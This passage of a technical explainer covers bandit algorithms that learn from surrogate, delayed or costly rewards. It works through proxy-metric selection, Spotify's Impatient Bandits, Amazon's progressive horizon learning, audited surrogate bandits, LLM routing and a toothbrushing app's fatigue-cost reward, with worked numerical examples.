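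In a second experiment, on about 95,000 subscribers, they combined this policy with a form of Thompson sampling. They retrained the policy on many resampled copies of the data and set each subscriber's chance of an offer to the share of copies in which an offer looked best. The 5,688 subscribers selected each received one of six offers at random. The policy they learned from the results would send only a thank-you email to a quarter of subscribers and one of the two smallest discounts to about half.

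Eighteen months after the first experiment began, the team could compare the index with actual revenue. A policy trained on the index earned $8 less per subscriber than one trained on 18-month revenue, with a 95% confidence interval from $24 less to $5 more. The two policies made the same choice for 72% of subscribers. Policies trained only on revenue from the first one to six months did not detectably beat offering no discounts. An index based on a single month also failed, probably because the discount was still running, so subscribers had not yet reacted to the return of the full price.

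Yang and colleagues estimate the total gain from both experiments at $4–5 million over three years. That estimate relies on the revenue the index predicts, so the 18-month comparison is the stronger evidence.

They also show that an index can choose the right action without estimating its effect accurately, as long as it gets the sign of the difference between any two actions right for each type of subscriber. If an index valued Shows A, B and C at 0.1, 0.9 and 0.5 active days per impression, every number would be wrong, but a bandit using it would still choose Show B. An error of any size is harmless unless it changes the order, which even a small error can do when two actions have similar values. Zhang and colleagues at Spotify note that the *Globe* method assumes its surrogates are perfect, whereas their own forecasts allow for imperfect ones.

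### Learning from past experiments

A company that has run hundreds of A/B tests can check arm-level agreement directly. It treats each past product change as an arm and asks whether the changes that raised the proxy also raised the long-term outcome.

Tripuraneni, Richardson and colleagues (2023), in *Choosing a Proxy Metric from Past Experiments*, define the quality of a proxy as the correlation between its measured effect in a new test and the true effect on the north star:

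quality = corr(Δᴺ, Δᴾ) / √(1 + Ξ / Var(Δᴾ))

Δᴺ and Δᴾ are the true effects on the north star and the proxy. Ξ is the variance of the noise in the measured proxy effect, which shrinks as the test gets larger, and Var(Δᴾ) is the variance of the true proxy effect across product changes. The ratio rises as the two true effects agree more closely and falls as the measured proxy effect gets noisier.

The best proxy therefore depends on the size of the test. Suppose one proxy has a true correlation of 0.4 with the north star and a noise ratio, Ξ/Var(Δᴾ), of 0.5, and another has a correlation of 0.8 and a noise ratio of 8. Their qualities are 0.33 and 0.27, so the first is better. With ten times as many users, the noise ratios fall to 0.05 and 0.8, the qualities become 0.39 and 0.60, and the second is better. *Blending Proxy Metrics with a North Star* (2026) extends this idea by combining the proxy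 with the north star, using weights that depend on the size of the test and the quality of the proxy.

The true correlation is hard to estimate because the same users supply both measurements. If one group in a test happens to contain more enthusiastic users, both the proxy and the north star will look better there, even if the change did nothing. *Evaluating for the Long Term* (Sigerson, Cunningham and colleagues, 2026), which reports a workshop of 26 experts from 15 online platforms and four universities, suggests demonstrating this by shuffling the labels that record who received which version. The shuffle removes any real effects, but the metrics will still appear to move together across experiments.

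Tripuraneni and colleagues illustrate the problem with simulated tests in which the true effects have a correlation of 0.2. The noise has a correlation of 0.7 and twice the variance of the true effects, so the measured effects would have a correlation of about 0.53. They remove this distortion with a hierarchical model, which assumes that the true effects in all tests come from one normal distribution and that each measurement equals the true effect plus noise. The size of the noise can be estimated from the users within each test.

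The team then looks for the weighted average of several proxies that has the highest quality. The mathematics is the same as choosing investments for the best return relative to risk, so two proxies that largely duplicate each other don't both get a large weight. They tried this on 307 A/B tests from a recommendation system, holding out each quarter of the tests in turn to evaluate weights fitted on the rest. In the results below, sensitivity is the share of tests in which the metric changed significantly. The proxy score is the number of tests in which the metric and the north star changed significantly in the same direction, minus the number in which they changed in opposite directions, rescaled.

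| Metric | Sensitivity | Proxy score | Proxy quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weights adapted to test size | 0.181 | 0.666 | 0.302 |
| Fixed weights, from an earlier method | 0.182 | 0.611 | 0.279 |
| Single metric 1 | 0.062 | 0.611 | 0.174 |
| Single metric 2 | 0.368 | 0.222 | 0.258 |
| Single metric 3 | 0.166 | 0.104 | 0.030 |

Combining metrics accounted for most of the improvement in quality over single metric 1. Adapting the weights to the size of the test added a little more.

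Zito, Greaves and colleagues (2023), in *Pareto Optimal Proxy Metrics*, keep sensitivity and agreement as separate objectives. For a set of weights ω on the available metrics, they calculate

sensitivity(ω) = (1/J) Σ 1(|tⱼ(ω)| > τ)

agreement(ω) = corr(Z̄ⱼ(ω), Ȳⱼ)

over J past experiments. Here tⱼ is the proxy's effect in experiment j divided by its standard error, τ is the threshold for statistical significance, Z̄ⱼ is the proxy's short-term effect and Ȳⱼ is the long-term effect on the north star. The sum counts the experiments in which the proxy changed significantly.

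Across 70 metrics and more than 300 experiments, the more sensitive metrics tended to agree less with the long-term effect. The north star's short-term value agreed most and was the least sensitive. The team divided sensitivity into 14 bands and found the weights with the highest agreement within each band. The resulting proxies trace the Pareto front, where neither sensitivity nor agreement can improve without reducing the other, and someone still has to choose among them.

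Their north star was daily active users, measured over the last week of 30-day experiments. On more than 500 later experiments, the chosen proxy was 8.5 times as sensitive as the short-term north star. Where the long-term effect was significant, the proxy detected it 72% of the time, against 40% for the short-term north star. The proxy never moved significantly in the opposite direction in these experiments, and the team reports that it did so in fewer than 1% of cases in other analyses. Their agreement measure doesn't remove the shared noise that Tripuraneni and colleagues correct for, so the correlations may be too high. The later experiments provide a separate check.

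Both methods assume that future changes will resemble past ones, and Zito and colleagues refit their proxy every five or six months. They also found several metrics that agreed with the north star metric but were too narrow to judge a whole experiment. They added them directly to the systems that learn what to recommend, and several of the resulting launches improved users' long-term experience.

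### How well surrogates predict real long-term effects

The largest published check of the surrogate index comes from Netflix. *Evaluating the Surrogate Index as a Decision-Making Tool* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2023) uses 200 A/B tests of personalisation algorithms, with 1,098 test arms, and predicts the average outcome over 63 days from its first 14 daily values. The index and the full 63 days of data led to the same statistical conclusion about 95% of the time. However, about 79% of the 63-day results were not significant, so an index that never detected an effect would have agreed that often.

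The results for launches are more informative. Of the changes that Netflix would have launched based on the index, 79% also had a significant positive effect at 63 days, and none were significantly harmful. These launches would have included 65% of all changes with a significant positive effect at 63 days. Netflix would need about 53% more two-week tests to make up for the improvements it missed, but it could run up to four times as many because each test would be shorter.

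Participants in the 2026 workshop mostly agreed that short- and long-term effects rarely have opposite signs. They also found it hard to beat the simplest surrogate, the short-term value of the long-term metric itself. But reversals do happen when a change affects the quality of what people see. Sigerson and colleagues report that when YouTube lowered the ranking of videos it classified as "trashy", watch time was down 0.5% after three weeks but had risen above the comparison group's after three months. Facebook removed several quality signals from some users' feeds, and those users were more active after one month but less active after two years. A recommendation bandit often makes this kind of choice, between an item that attracts attention and one that people find worthwhile after they open it.

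Workshop participants were less supportive of indices fitted on ordinary user histories. In a 21-month experiment on the number of advertisements at Pandora, a music service, methods that relied on such data often gave biased estimates, sometimes with the wrong sign. But two platforms reported that their historical indices usually led to the same launch decisions as the true outcomes. Participants preferred surrogates learned from experiments, but few companies have enough long experiments to fit them. The long experiments they do have are also a biased sample, because teams stop obviously bad changes early.

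These checks concern decisions about whole product changes, which compare large groups of users. The simplest surrogate, active days in the first two weeks, is much less useful as a bandit's reward because a single recommendation barely changes it. The bandit needs signals closer to the action, such as the second-episode play, and the evidence for those signals has to come from experiments on similar actions. Sigerson and colleagues warn that a surrogate learned from notification tests could be very misleading for ranking tests. Even within one kind of test, a team that tries to raise the surrogate can break its relationship with the long-term outcome. For example, if activity on day seven has predicted activity on day 60, the team can raise day-seven activity by sending everyone a notification every seven days, without necessarily raising activity on day 60.

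## Learning when the true outcome is late or costly to observe

A team that doesn't want to rely on a surrogate alone can either wait for the true outcome or keep it as the target and update a forecast of it as partial results arrive.

Suppose the streaming service shows one of its three shows to 1,000 subscribers a day and picks at random until the first 60-day results arrive. It gets about 313 active days per 1,000 impressions instead of the 400 from Show B, so it loses about 5,200 active days over the 60 days. It can then switch to Show B. A bandit trained on clicks soon settles on Show A, which loses about 9,600 active days over the same period and another 160 every day afterwards. Waiting loses fewer active days here, but only because the same three shows are still on offer two months later. If the service adds new shows every day, many will no longer be new by the time their first full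 results arrive.

Much of the research on delayed feedback is about learning well despite the wait. *Linear and Neural Dueling Bandits with Delayed Feedback* (2026) lists bandit algorithms that handle random delays and results excluded for missing a cut-off. In advertising, where the outcome is usually a purchase, a common error is to treat someone who hasn't bought yet as someone who never will. Suppose 10% of people who click eventually buy, but only a fifth of those purchases happen within a day. Yesterday's clicks will show a purchase rate of 2%, so a new advertisement will look worse than an equally good old one. *DMRL* (2026), a paper on advertising recommendation, lists several remedies, such as modelling the time since the click and correcting the labels later, but notes that they mainly suit yes-or-no outcomes. A 60-day count of active days, by contrast, builds up gradually, so each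 day's viewing gives some information about the total.

### Spotify's long-term score

Maystre and colleagues kept the 60-day outcome as the target and split it into two parts that Spotify could estimate separately:

score = P(discovery | impression) × E[active days over 60 days | discovery]

A discovery is the first time a listener plays a particular podcast. Active days are the days she plays that podcast, including the day of the discovery. The team calls the first factor clickiness and writes the second as 1 + stickiness, where stickiness is the expected number of later days she returns.

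If we count a click on one of our three shows as a discovery, the score equals the active days per impression from the first section. The last column of the table gives the score each show would get if it were too new to have its own estimate and the service assumed 4 active days per discovery.

| Show | Probability of discovery | Active days per discovery | Score | Score with the default of 4 days |
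|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.12 | 2 | 0.24 | 0.48 |
| B | 0.08 | 5 | 0.40 | 0.32 |
| C | 0.05 | 6 | 0.30 | 0.20 |

Spotify can estimate the second factor because it counts days with the recommended podcast, not days on the whole app. Counting this way removes most of the noise that makes retention a poor direct reward. Spotify can also credit the recommendation with nearly all of those days. In one comparison, the system chose podcasts for some listeners but never displayed the promotions, and those listeners were about a tenth as likely to discover the chosen podcast as listeners who were shown the promotions.

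Counting days with one podcast could still mislead if each new habit merely replaced an old one. A nine-week A/B test suggests that at least some of the listening was additional. Ranking a single shelf of the home page by the score raised total podcast listening across the app by 1.7% in the eighth week. The number of people who made a lasting discovery rose by 5.4%. The increase in listening took weeks to develop, so an early measurement would have understated it.

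Crediting the recommendation with the whole result works only for podcasts the listener has never tried. For familiar ones, Maystre and colleagues use a fuller formula:

value = (P(listen | recommended) − P(listen | not recommended)) × (future days if she listens − future days if she doesn't)

Suppose a subscriber has a 60% chance of playing her daily news podcast if the app recommends it and 55% if it doesn't. For a comedy podcast she has half forgotten, the chances are 20% and 5%. The recommendation adds 5 percentage points for the news podcast and 15 for the comedy, although she is much more likely to play the news. In Spotify's offline analysis, too, recommendations often had the greatest effect on podcasts that people had played little. The team had not yet tested this version live.

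Spotify estimates stickiness using a list of numbers, u, that it already has to describe each listener's taste. For each podcast, it fits a second list, θ, so that θᵀu predicts how many days such a listener will return. It trains on data from people who discovered the podcast anywhere on the app, including through search, and so assumes that listeners who find a podcast through a promotion behave afterwards like those who searched for it. In a one-week test of home-page promotions, the predictions matched the observed results almost perfectly.

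In that test, the score produced fewer first plays than a policy that maximised the chance of a first play, but 32% more active days among the listeners whose recommendation changed. Median listening time rose by more than 80%, so a few devoted fans can't explain the result.

### Why the score cannot judge new shows

The training data includes only listeners who discovered the podcast at least 60 days earlier, because the count of active days is incomplete for anyone more recent. A podcast released last month has no such listeners, so Spotify's system gave it a fixed stickiness value regardless of its content.

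The last column of the table shows the effect. If all three shows are new, the default multiplies every click probability by 4, so the shows rank as they would by clicks alone, and Show A ranks first. If only Show C is new, its score falls from 0.30 to 0.20, which puts it behind Show A. This hurts new creators most, since all of their shows are new. More traffic doesn't help, because listeners who discovered a podcast last week won't have 60-day totals yet, no matter how many of them there are.

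### Forecasting from partial results

Ten days after a podcast's release, Spotify knows which of the first listeners have come back and when, but not how many active days the podcast will bring over 60 days. Zhang and colleagues call this early data progressive feedback. Their algorithm, Impatient Bandits, uses it to update a forecast of the 60-day total every day.

The algorithm records each discovery as a list of 60 numbers, Y = (Y₁, …, Y₆₀). Each number is 1 if the listener played the podcast that day and 0 otherwise, and the reward is their sum. One number becomes available each day.

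Two Gaussian distributions, the familiar bell curve extended to lists of numbers, describe how these records vary:

θ ~ N(μ, Σ)  and  Y | θ ~ N(θ, V)

Here θ is a podcast's average record, with one listening rate for each of the 60 days, and μ is the average record for podcasts in general. The matrix Σ describes how podcasts differ, including how strongly a high listening rate on day 3 goes with a high rate on day 40. The matrix V describes how individual listeners vary around their podcast's average. The Gaussian assumption gives a simple formula for the update. Individual listeners' records contain only zeros and ones, but averages over many listeners are close to Gaussian.

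The system estimates μ, Σ and V from older podcasts. Together they form the prior, the system's assumptions about a new podcast before anyone has heard it. Zhang and colleagues fitted the prior on 200 podcasts that first appeared in late 2021 and tested it on 200 from early 2022, using 8.77 million listening records in total. They set μ to the average of the older podcasts' daily rates, Σ to the variation between podcasts, and V to the average variation between listeners of the same podcast. The prior can also differ by category, such as news or comedy.

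Each day brings one more result for every recent listener, and the system updates its estimates of all 60 daily rates, including those for days still to come. One listener's days are correlated, so the update counts only the part of each new result that her earlier days didn't predict. If she has played the podcast nine days in a row, a tenth day adds little information. On the 200 podcasts held back for checking, the forecasts of the total were fairly accurate after ten days.

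The algorithm uses Thompson sampling. For each podcast, it draws one plausible set of 60 daily rates and adds them up. It then recommends the podcast with the highest total.

Unlike the surrogate index, this method tracks the uncertainty in its forecast and replaces the forecast with observed outcomes as they arrive.

### A worked update with two outcomes

To make the method easier to follow, suppose each show has two outcomes instead of 60, an early return rate and a later one. We measure both in standard deviations from the average of older shows, so each has a prior mean of 0 and a variance of 1. Across older shows, their correlation is 0.8.

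A new show's first listeners have an average early result of 1.0. Because the group is small, this average has a noise variance of 0.25. The forecast for the later rate is then

mean = 0.8 / (1 + 0.25) × 1.0 = 0.64

variance = 1 − 0.8² / (1 + 0.25) = 0.488

The early result cuts the variance of the system's belief about the later rate by about half, without that rate being observed. The expected value is 0.64 rather than 1.0, partly because the early result is noisy and partly because a strong start doesn't always last.

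With an unlimited number of listeners, the noise would disappear, the mean would rise to 0.8 and the variance would fall to 1 − 0.8² = 0.36. The remaining uncertainty comes from the imperfect link between early and later returns, and only later results can reduce it.

Suppose these later results average a disappointing 0.2, again with a noise variance of 0.25 and with noise unrelated to the early noise. The updated mean is a weighted average of the forecast and the new result, where each weight is one divided by the variance:

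mean = (0.64 / 0.488 + 0.2 / 0.25) / (1 / 0.488 + 1 / 0.25) = 0.35

The variance falls to 0.17. If the only competitor is an established show with a known later rate of 0.9, Thompson sampling would pick the new show on about 35% of visits after the early result and about 9% after the later result.

### How much early results can reduce regret

Zhang and colleagues prove a limit on the expected regret per user on day t:

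regret ≤ exp(−VoPF(t)) × σ√(2K log K / (σ²/s² + n)) + rounding error

K is the number of podcasts, and n is the number of users whose full 60 days have passed. The variance σ² measures how much the reward differs among listeners of one podcast, and s² measures how much the average reward differs among podcasts. The rounding error is small when the system makes many recommendations a day.

Without the exponential factor, this is the limit for a learner that waits for complete outcomes. During the first 60 days, n is zero, so the limit becomes s√(2K log K). The number of users doesn't appear in that expression, so a large service that waits has no better guarantee than a small one.

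VoPF stands for the value of progressive feedback. It measures how much the partial results reduce uncertainty about a podcast's average reward, beyond what complete outcomes already reveal:

VoPF = ½ log(variance using complete outcomes only / variance using partial results too)

In the two-outcome example, if the later rate is the reward, the early result reduces the variance from 1 to 0.488 before any later result arrives. VoPF is ½ log(1/0.488), or about 0.36, and exp(−0.36) is about 0.70, so the early result lowers the limit on regret by about 30%. VoPF is zero when early results reveal nothing about the reward, and the learner then gains nothing by using them. If they predict the reward perfectly, the algorithm behaves as if there were no delay.

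VoPF is calculated as if every user so far had received the podcast, so it depends on the data and not on the algorithm. A team can therefore estimate it from old logs to compare early signals before building anything. The proof assumes that the prior is correct, and it gives an upper limit on regret, not a forecast of actual regret. In simulations on artificial data, however, the reduction in regret closely matched VoPF's prediction.

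### Simulations with real listening records

The team then simulated a choice among 200 podcasts. For each recommendation, they drew the record of a real listener who had discovered that podcast. Four versions of Thompson sampling started from the same fitted prior.

| Learner | What it learns from | Regret |
|---|---|---|
| Day-two proxy | Whether the listener returns the day after discovery | Keeps growing throughout |
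| Delayed | Complete 60-day totals only | Similar to the proxy until day 60, then grows more slowly |
| Progressive | Each day's result as it arrives | Much lower in the first 60 days |
| Oracle | The 60-day total, available at once | Lowest, but impossible in practice |

The progressive learner did only slightly worse than the oracle. A learner that uses only the day-two proxy never learns which podcasts keep their audience, although the proxy seems sensible because the goal is repeated listening.

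Most of the progressive learner's advantage came from the prior. When the team replaced the fitted prior with one that assumed no relationship between days, regret rose to about the delayed learner's level. Early results are useful only if the system has learned from older podcasts how early results relate to later results. A service with no history would have to collect some first, and one whose new shows behave differently from its old ones would make poor forecasts. Zhang and colleagues don't establish when old data will produce an accurate prior.

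In another simulation, a new podcast replaced the oldest of the 60 available each day. The delayed learner never caught up, because each podcast left the catalogue at about the time its first complete results arrived. Over 340 days it did no better than the day-two proxy, and the progressive learner had less than half the regret of either.

### The live test at Spotify

The team ran a two-month A/B test of the forecasts with hundreds of millions of users, on a home-page shelf of podcasts that the listener hadn't tried. The control group's ranking used the score by Maystre and colleagues, with stickiness estimated from complete 60-day records. The other group's ranking used the same formula and click model, but estimated stickiness from both complete and partial records.

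For recently released podcasts, the new ranking produced nearly 30% more discoveries per impression. Active days, return days and minutes over 60 days each rose by more than 50% per impression. Recent podcasts received only about 2% more impressions in total, so the gains came mainly from choosing different podcasts and showing them to different people. Six months later, when the team could calculate how sticky each podcast was, they found that the new ranking had moved impressions away from the less sticky half and towards the stickiest.

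Across all podcasts on the shelf, active days per impression rose by 7%, while minutes and return days rose by more than 10%. Discoveries per impression fell slightly, so a team that judged the test by discoveries alone might have rejected the change. After further tests on other parts of the app, Spotify rolled the method out to all users.

The live system ranked podcasts by their average forecast instead of using Thompson sampling, and it never explored deliberately. Zhang and colleagues say exploration was not a priority for the team that ran the test. The results therefore support forecasting from partial records, but they don't show what exploration would add. Spotify could manage without exploration partly because it learns from discoveries anywhere on the app, including when users search for a podcast that the shelf never displays. On a service where people find new shows only through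 the bandit, the system might never collect the data needed to correct a show's poor early forecast.

### Moving to longer horizons at Amazon

*Progressive Horizon Learning* (Yi, Zumwalt and colleagues, 2023) describes a method from Amazon that uses early results without needing a Gaussian model. It trains one neural network to predict an outcome at several horizons, such as retention after 1, 7, 14, 30 and 60 days. The prediction for each horizon feeds into the prediction for the next.

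A customer who joined ten days ago has results for days 1 and 7 but not for day 14. The training objective leaves out the missing ones:

objective = (1/N) Σᵢ Σₜ λₜ mᵢₜ f(yᵢₜ, ŷᵢₜ)

Here f is the error between the outcome yᵢₜ and the prediction ŷᵢₜ for customer i at horizon t, and λₜ is the weight of that horizon. The mask mᵢₜ is 1 if the outcome is known and 0 if it isn't. Each customer therefore contributes to training from the first day, and more so as later outcomes become known.

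The system then recommends the item with the highest predicted outcome at the longest horizon that counts as reliable. A horizon might qualify once it has 10,000 completed outcomes and an AUC above 0.7. In its first weeks the system maximises a short-term proxy, and it moves to longer horizons as they qualify. It explores by choosing some items at random or by giving higher-scoring items a higher chance of being chosen. Unlike Impatient Bandits, it doesn't calculate how uncertain each long-term forecast is.

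In simulations with ten items and a 30-day outcome, this system needed two days of random recommendations before it could start learning, while models trained only on the final outcome needed 31. By about day 15, before any 30-day outcome was available, it outperformed all the alternatives. One simple bandit trained on one-day results did worse than random choice for almost the whole simulation.

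Amazon also ran two live comparisons. In one, the system raised 30-day retention by 0.68% over the existing rules, while a simpler bandit trained on a short-term surrogate raised it by 0.21%, each with a margin of 0.12 points. In the other, the system raised 28-day engagement by 4.1%, compared with 2.5% for random recommendations. These results don't isolate the effect of the changing horizon, because the new system also used a larger model and a compressed description of each customer, pre-trained on years of behaviour. In an offline test, that description alone let the model match its earlier accuracy with a tenth of the training data.

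### Buying a limited number of true outcomes

Sometimes the obstacle to observing the true outcome is money or effort rather than delay. The streaming service could pay someone to ask a subscriber whether she was glad she watched Show B, but it can't interview everyone. In mobile health, a phone can count steps automatically, while broader measures of health are harder to collect.

Lee and Kosorok (2026), in *The Surrogate Is Not the Reward*, propose the Audited Surrogate Bandit for such cases. The system chooses an action, sees a surrogate, and then decides whether to request the true outcome. It can request at most B true outcomes over T recommendations.

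The surrogate never becomes the reward. The system uses it to predict the true outcome, then corrects the prediction whenever it buys the real one:

feedback = h + (Q/ρ)(Y − h)

Here h is the prediction, Y is the true outcome, and ρ is the probability of buying it. Q is 1 if the system buys the outcome and 0 if it doesn't. Suppose the prediction is 0.3, the system buys the outcome with probability 0.2, and the true outcome is 1. If it buys, the feedback is 0.3 + 0.7/0.2 = 3.8. If it doesn't, the feedback is 0.3. The average is

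0.2 × 3.8 + 0.8 × 0.3 = 1

which equals the true outcome, even though the prediction was poor. Dividing by ρ has the same purpose as dividing by p in off-policy evaluation.

A better prediction makes the feedback less noisy without changing its average. With h = 0.9, the feedback is 1.4 or 0.9, which still averages 1, but its variance falls from 1.96 to 0.04. The correction works only if the system chooses cases at random, with a known, nonzero probability for every relevant case. Interviews could violate this condition, because a subscriber who refuses to answer leaves Y missing even when Q is 1. If dissatisfied subscribers refuse more often, the correction won't remove the bias.

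The system sets ρ according to how much it expects to learn. It weights several candidate policies and raises the weights of those that do well. If every policy still in contention would recommend Show B to this subscriber, her answer can't help the system choose between them, so it avoids interviewing her. If the policies disagree, the value of an interview depends on how uncertain the outcome remains once the surrogate is known.

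Suppose half of the subscribers finish an episode and half stop midway. The system's satisfaction predictions have a typical error of 0.1 for those who finish and 0.3 for those who stop. If the budget covers 20% of subscribers, the best plan makes the interview rate ρ proportional to the typical error, so the system interviews 10% of those who finish and 30% of those who stop. The part of the variance that depends on the interview rates is then a fifth lower than if the system interviewed 20% of each group.

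Lee and Kosorok prove that, apart from logarithmic factors, regret against the best of N candidate policies grows no faster than

√(KT log N) × (1 + √(T/B))

where K is the number of actions. If the system buys every outcome, the last factor is 2. If it buys 4% of them, the factor is 1 + √25 = 6, so the limit on regret is three times as high. The guarantee holds even if the predictions are wrong. The team also proves that no algorithm can avoid the √(T/B) cost in the worst case, again apart from logarithmic factors.

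Seeing the surrogate before deciding whether to buy the true outcome can greatly reduce regret. Lee and Kosorok construct an example in which the surrogate doesn't reveal which of two actions is better, but does reveal whether the true outcome would show this. A system that sees the surrogate first can wait for an informative case and buy its true outcome, which keeps total expected regret at or below 0.5 however long the system runs. A system that must decide beforehand wastes purchases on uninformative cases, and its worst-case regret is at least T/(8B).

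The test on real behaviour used KuaiRec, a dataset in which nearly every user has watched nearly every video. The bandit chose one of five videos. Its free surrogate was whether the user watched for more than seven seconds, and the outcome it could buy was the share of the video watched. Both the method and the one it was compared with used disagreement between the policies to decide which outcomes to buy, but the comparison method ignored the surrogate in that decision.

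The surrogate helped most when the budget covered 4–8% of outcomes. At 2%, the initial learning phase used up most of the budget. At the highest budgets, up to 24%, both methods observed so many outcomes that choosing them carefully made little difference. At some budgets the two methods ended with almost equally good policies, although the Audited Surrogate Bandit accumulated less regret. This was an offline benchmark with only nine candidate policies and an outcome that takes minutes to observe, so the method still needs a live test on a costly or long-term outcome.

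The same correction is useful when the proxy is a language model's grade and people check a random sample of the grades. *Anytime-Valid Empirical Likelihood Inference from LLM Annotations with Adaptive Human Auditing* (2026) simulates such audits with deliberately faulty AI judges. The statistical guarantees held when all the judges scored too high, when their errors were strongly correlated, and when they all failed on the same 8% of items. Because the audits are random, worse judges make the estimates less efficient but not invalid.

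### Predicted rewards for the actions not taken

The Audited Surrogate Bandit corrects predictions for the action it chose, but predictions can also fill in results for the other actions. *Correlation-Aware Contextual Bandits with Surrogate Rewards for LLM Routing* (Sridhar, Mahdavi and colleagues, 2026) uses them to decide which language model should answer each query. The reward is the answer's accuracy minus a charge for its cost. Running every model on every query would be too expensive, so the system observes the true reward only for the model it picks. A predictor trained on old benchmark results estimates rewards for models that tend to perform similarly on such queries.

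One version of the algorithm combines the true and predicted rewards in a single statistical model. It first subtracts from each predicted reward an estimate of how much the predictor overrates or underrates that language model. If there are K language models and the system gets predicted rewards for m of them on each query, the main term in the regret bound depends on K/(m + 1) instead of K. With 12 language models and three predictions per query, learning is about as hard as it would be with three language models and no predictions. However, the bound also has a term that grows with the noise in the predictions, which can cancel the benefit.

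Another weakness is that the algorithm estimates bias by comparing predictions with its own current estimates, not with purchased true outcomes. If those current estimates are wrong, the correction will be too. The Audited Surrogate Bandit avoids this problem.

A second version therefore keeps two learners, one that uses only true rewards and one that also uses predictions, and gradually gives more weight to whichever performs better. Its regret bound is about as low as that of the better learner. With linear models, it beat the combined version at every level of cost sensitivity on the SPROUT and RouterBench benchmarks. It improved on the strongest competing online method by an average of 7.0% on a benchmark built from the Open LLM Leaderboard, 2.3% on RouterBench and 0.8% on SPROUT.

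*Multi-Armed Bandits With Machine Learning-Generated Surrogate Rewards* (2025) protects against bias more directly, by comparing predictions with true rewards for the same arm. Suppose a predictor gives Show B an average reward of 0.5 across 10,000 subscribers. The service also knows the true rewards for 100 of them, and for this group the predictions average 0.6 and the true rewards 0.4. The predictions are 0.2 too high, so the service subtracts 0.2 from 0.5 to get a corrected estimate of 0.3. This subtraction cancels any constant bias. The resulting limit on regret is never worse than the best possible without predictions, and it is better whenever predicted and true rewards are correlated for at least one inferior arm.

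Sridhar and colleagues' analysis also assumes a constant bias for each language model, but when they checked, they found errors that varied with the query. For example, a predictor might overrate a model on mathematics and underrate it on translation, and subtracting the average error would not correct both. When the predictions are misleading, the system can limit the damage by falling back on the learner that uses only true rewards.

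## Charging an action for its later costs

Spotify's long-term score credits a recommendation with the later listening it brings. But an action can also change how well the next actions work. A subscriber may open the app and watch if the streaming service sends her a notification about Show B tonight, but if it has sent one every night for two weeks, she may have stopped reading them. The earlier notifications cause this message fatigue, but it lowers the rewards recorded for the later ones. A bandit that records one reward per action therefore attributes the fatigue to the wrong messages.

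### Why a bandit treats the later cost as zero

Full reinforcement learning accounts for such costs through the Bellman equation, which defines an action's value as the reward it brings now plus the value of the situation it leads to:

value(s, a) = E[R | s, a] + γ E[V(s′) | s, a]

Here s is the user's current state, a is 1 if the system sends a message and 0 if it doesn't, and R is the immediate reward. The next state is s′, and V(s′) is the total reward the system can still collect from there if it makes the best choices. The factor γ, which is at most 1, discounts later rewards. Comparing the two actions gives a rule for when to send:

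E[R | s, 1] − E[R | s, 0] > η(s)

η(s) = γ × (E[V(s′) | s, 0] − E[V(s′) | s, 1])

The left side of the first line is the message's immediate gain, and η is the future reward that the system gives up by sending it. Suppose tonight's message adds 20 minutes of viewing but makes each of the next ten messages add 3 minutes less. If γ is 1, η is 30 minutes, so the service shouldn't send the message.

A contextual bandit assumes that the user's next state doesn't depend on the system's current action. The two expectations in η are then equal, η is zero, and the bandit favours any message with an immediate gain. Adding the number of recent messages to the context doesn't solve the problem. The bandit can then learn that messages work badly on a subscriber who has already had many, and send fewer once she reaches that point. But its estimate of the value of tonight's message still doesn't include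 the effect of bringing her closer to that point.

A designer can restore a rough version of η by subtracting a cost, C(s), from the reward whenever the system sends a message. The bandit then favours sending only if the immediate gain is greater than C(s). *Replicable Bandits for Digital Health Interventions* (Zhang, Closser and colleagues, 2024) describes such a term as a way to approximate full reinforcement learning with a bandit. Because the designer supplies the cost in advance, the system doesn't have to learn how users move from one state to another. The quality of the approximation depends on how well the designer understands what makes people stop responding.

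### The reward in a toothbrushing app

Oralytics is an app that encourages adults at risk of dental disease to brush their teeth. Each user gets an electric toothbrush with sensors. Twice a day, before the user's usual brushing times, a bandit decides whether to send a message, for a total of 140 decisions per user over 70 days. The bandit uses Thompson sampling and learns from all users' pooled data.

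In *Reward Design For An Online Reinforcement Learning Algorithm Supporting Oral Self-Care*, Trella, Zhang and colleagues (2022) explain why they didn't use full reinforcement learning. Brushing data are noisy, and each user supplies too little to estimate how a message changes her later states. The algorithm also has to run for months without intervention, because a team can't easily change it once a clinical trial has begun.

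The team wants to maximise brushing quality, which it defines in seconds as

Q = min(B − P, 180)

where B is how long the user brushes and P is how long she presses too hard. Someone who brushes for 130 seconds and presses too hard for 10 of them scores 120. The cap prevents the system from encouraging people to brush too much. Without it, getting someone to brush for five minutes instead of three would earn as much as getting someone who would have skipped brushing to do it for two minutes. Dentists recommend 120 seconds, so the score still rises for a minute beyond their advice.

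The team also considered rewarding people for brushing all four parts of the mouth evenly. It dropped the idea because the toothbrush recorded evenness in only about 82% of pilot sessions. Recording it required a Bluetooth connection and a user standing close enough to the dock.

The bandit's reward is R = Q − C. The cost C depends on two running averages over the past 14 decisions, or one week:

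B̄ = c Σ γʲ⁻¹ Qₜ₋ⱼ  and  Ā = c Σ γʲ⁻¹ Aₜ₋ⱼ

B̄ is the user's recent brushing quality. Ā is the weighted share of recent decisions at which she got a message, where A is 1 for a message and 0 for none. The sums run over j from 1 to 14, γ is 13/14, and c makes the weights add up to 1. The latest decision gets about 11% of the weight and the oldest about 4%, because the team expects recent messages to matter most for fatigue.

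If the system doesn't send a message, the cost is zero. If it does, the cost is

C = ξ₁ × 1(B̄ > 111 and Ā > 0.5) + ξ₂ × 1(Ā > 0.8)

where 1(…) equals 1 if the condition holds and 0 otherwise, and ξ₁ and ξ₂ are the sizes of the two penalties. The first penalty applies to people who already brush well and have had messages on more than about half of recent occasions. The second applies to anyone who has had them on more than about 80%. Good brushers have a lower limit because the team believes that unnecessary messages annoy them sooner. The figure of 111 seconds is the median brushing time in an earlier study, with longer sessions counted as 120 seconds. The other two thresholds are the team's judgement. An earlier bandit for an exercise app also had a term for delayed effects, but Trella and colleagues note that it depended only on past messages and not on how the user was doing.

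With both penalties set at 100, the formula gives these costs:

| User | Recent brushing, B̄ | Recent messages, Ā | First penalty | Second penalty | Cost of a message |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good brusher | 130 | 0.60 | 100 | 0 | 100 |
| The same user after more messages | 130 | 0.85 | 100 | 100 | 200 |
| Poor brusher | 60 | 0.60 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

A cost of 100 effectively acts as a ban. If the good brusher would score an average of 130 tonight without a message, the cap means that a message can add at most 50, which is less than the cost. But the ban is short. If her messages were spread evenly over the week, two decisions without one would lower her average from 0.60 to about 0.47, and the cost would no longer apply.

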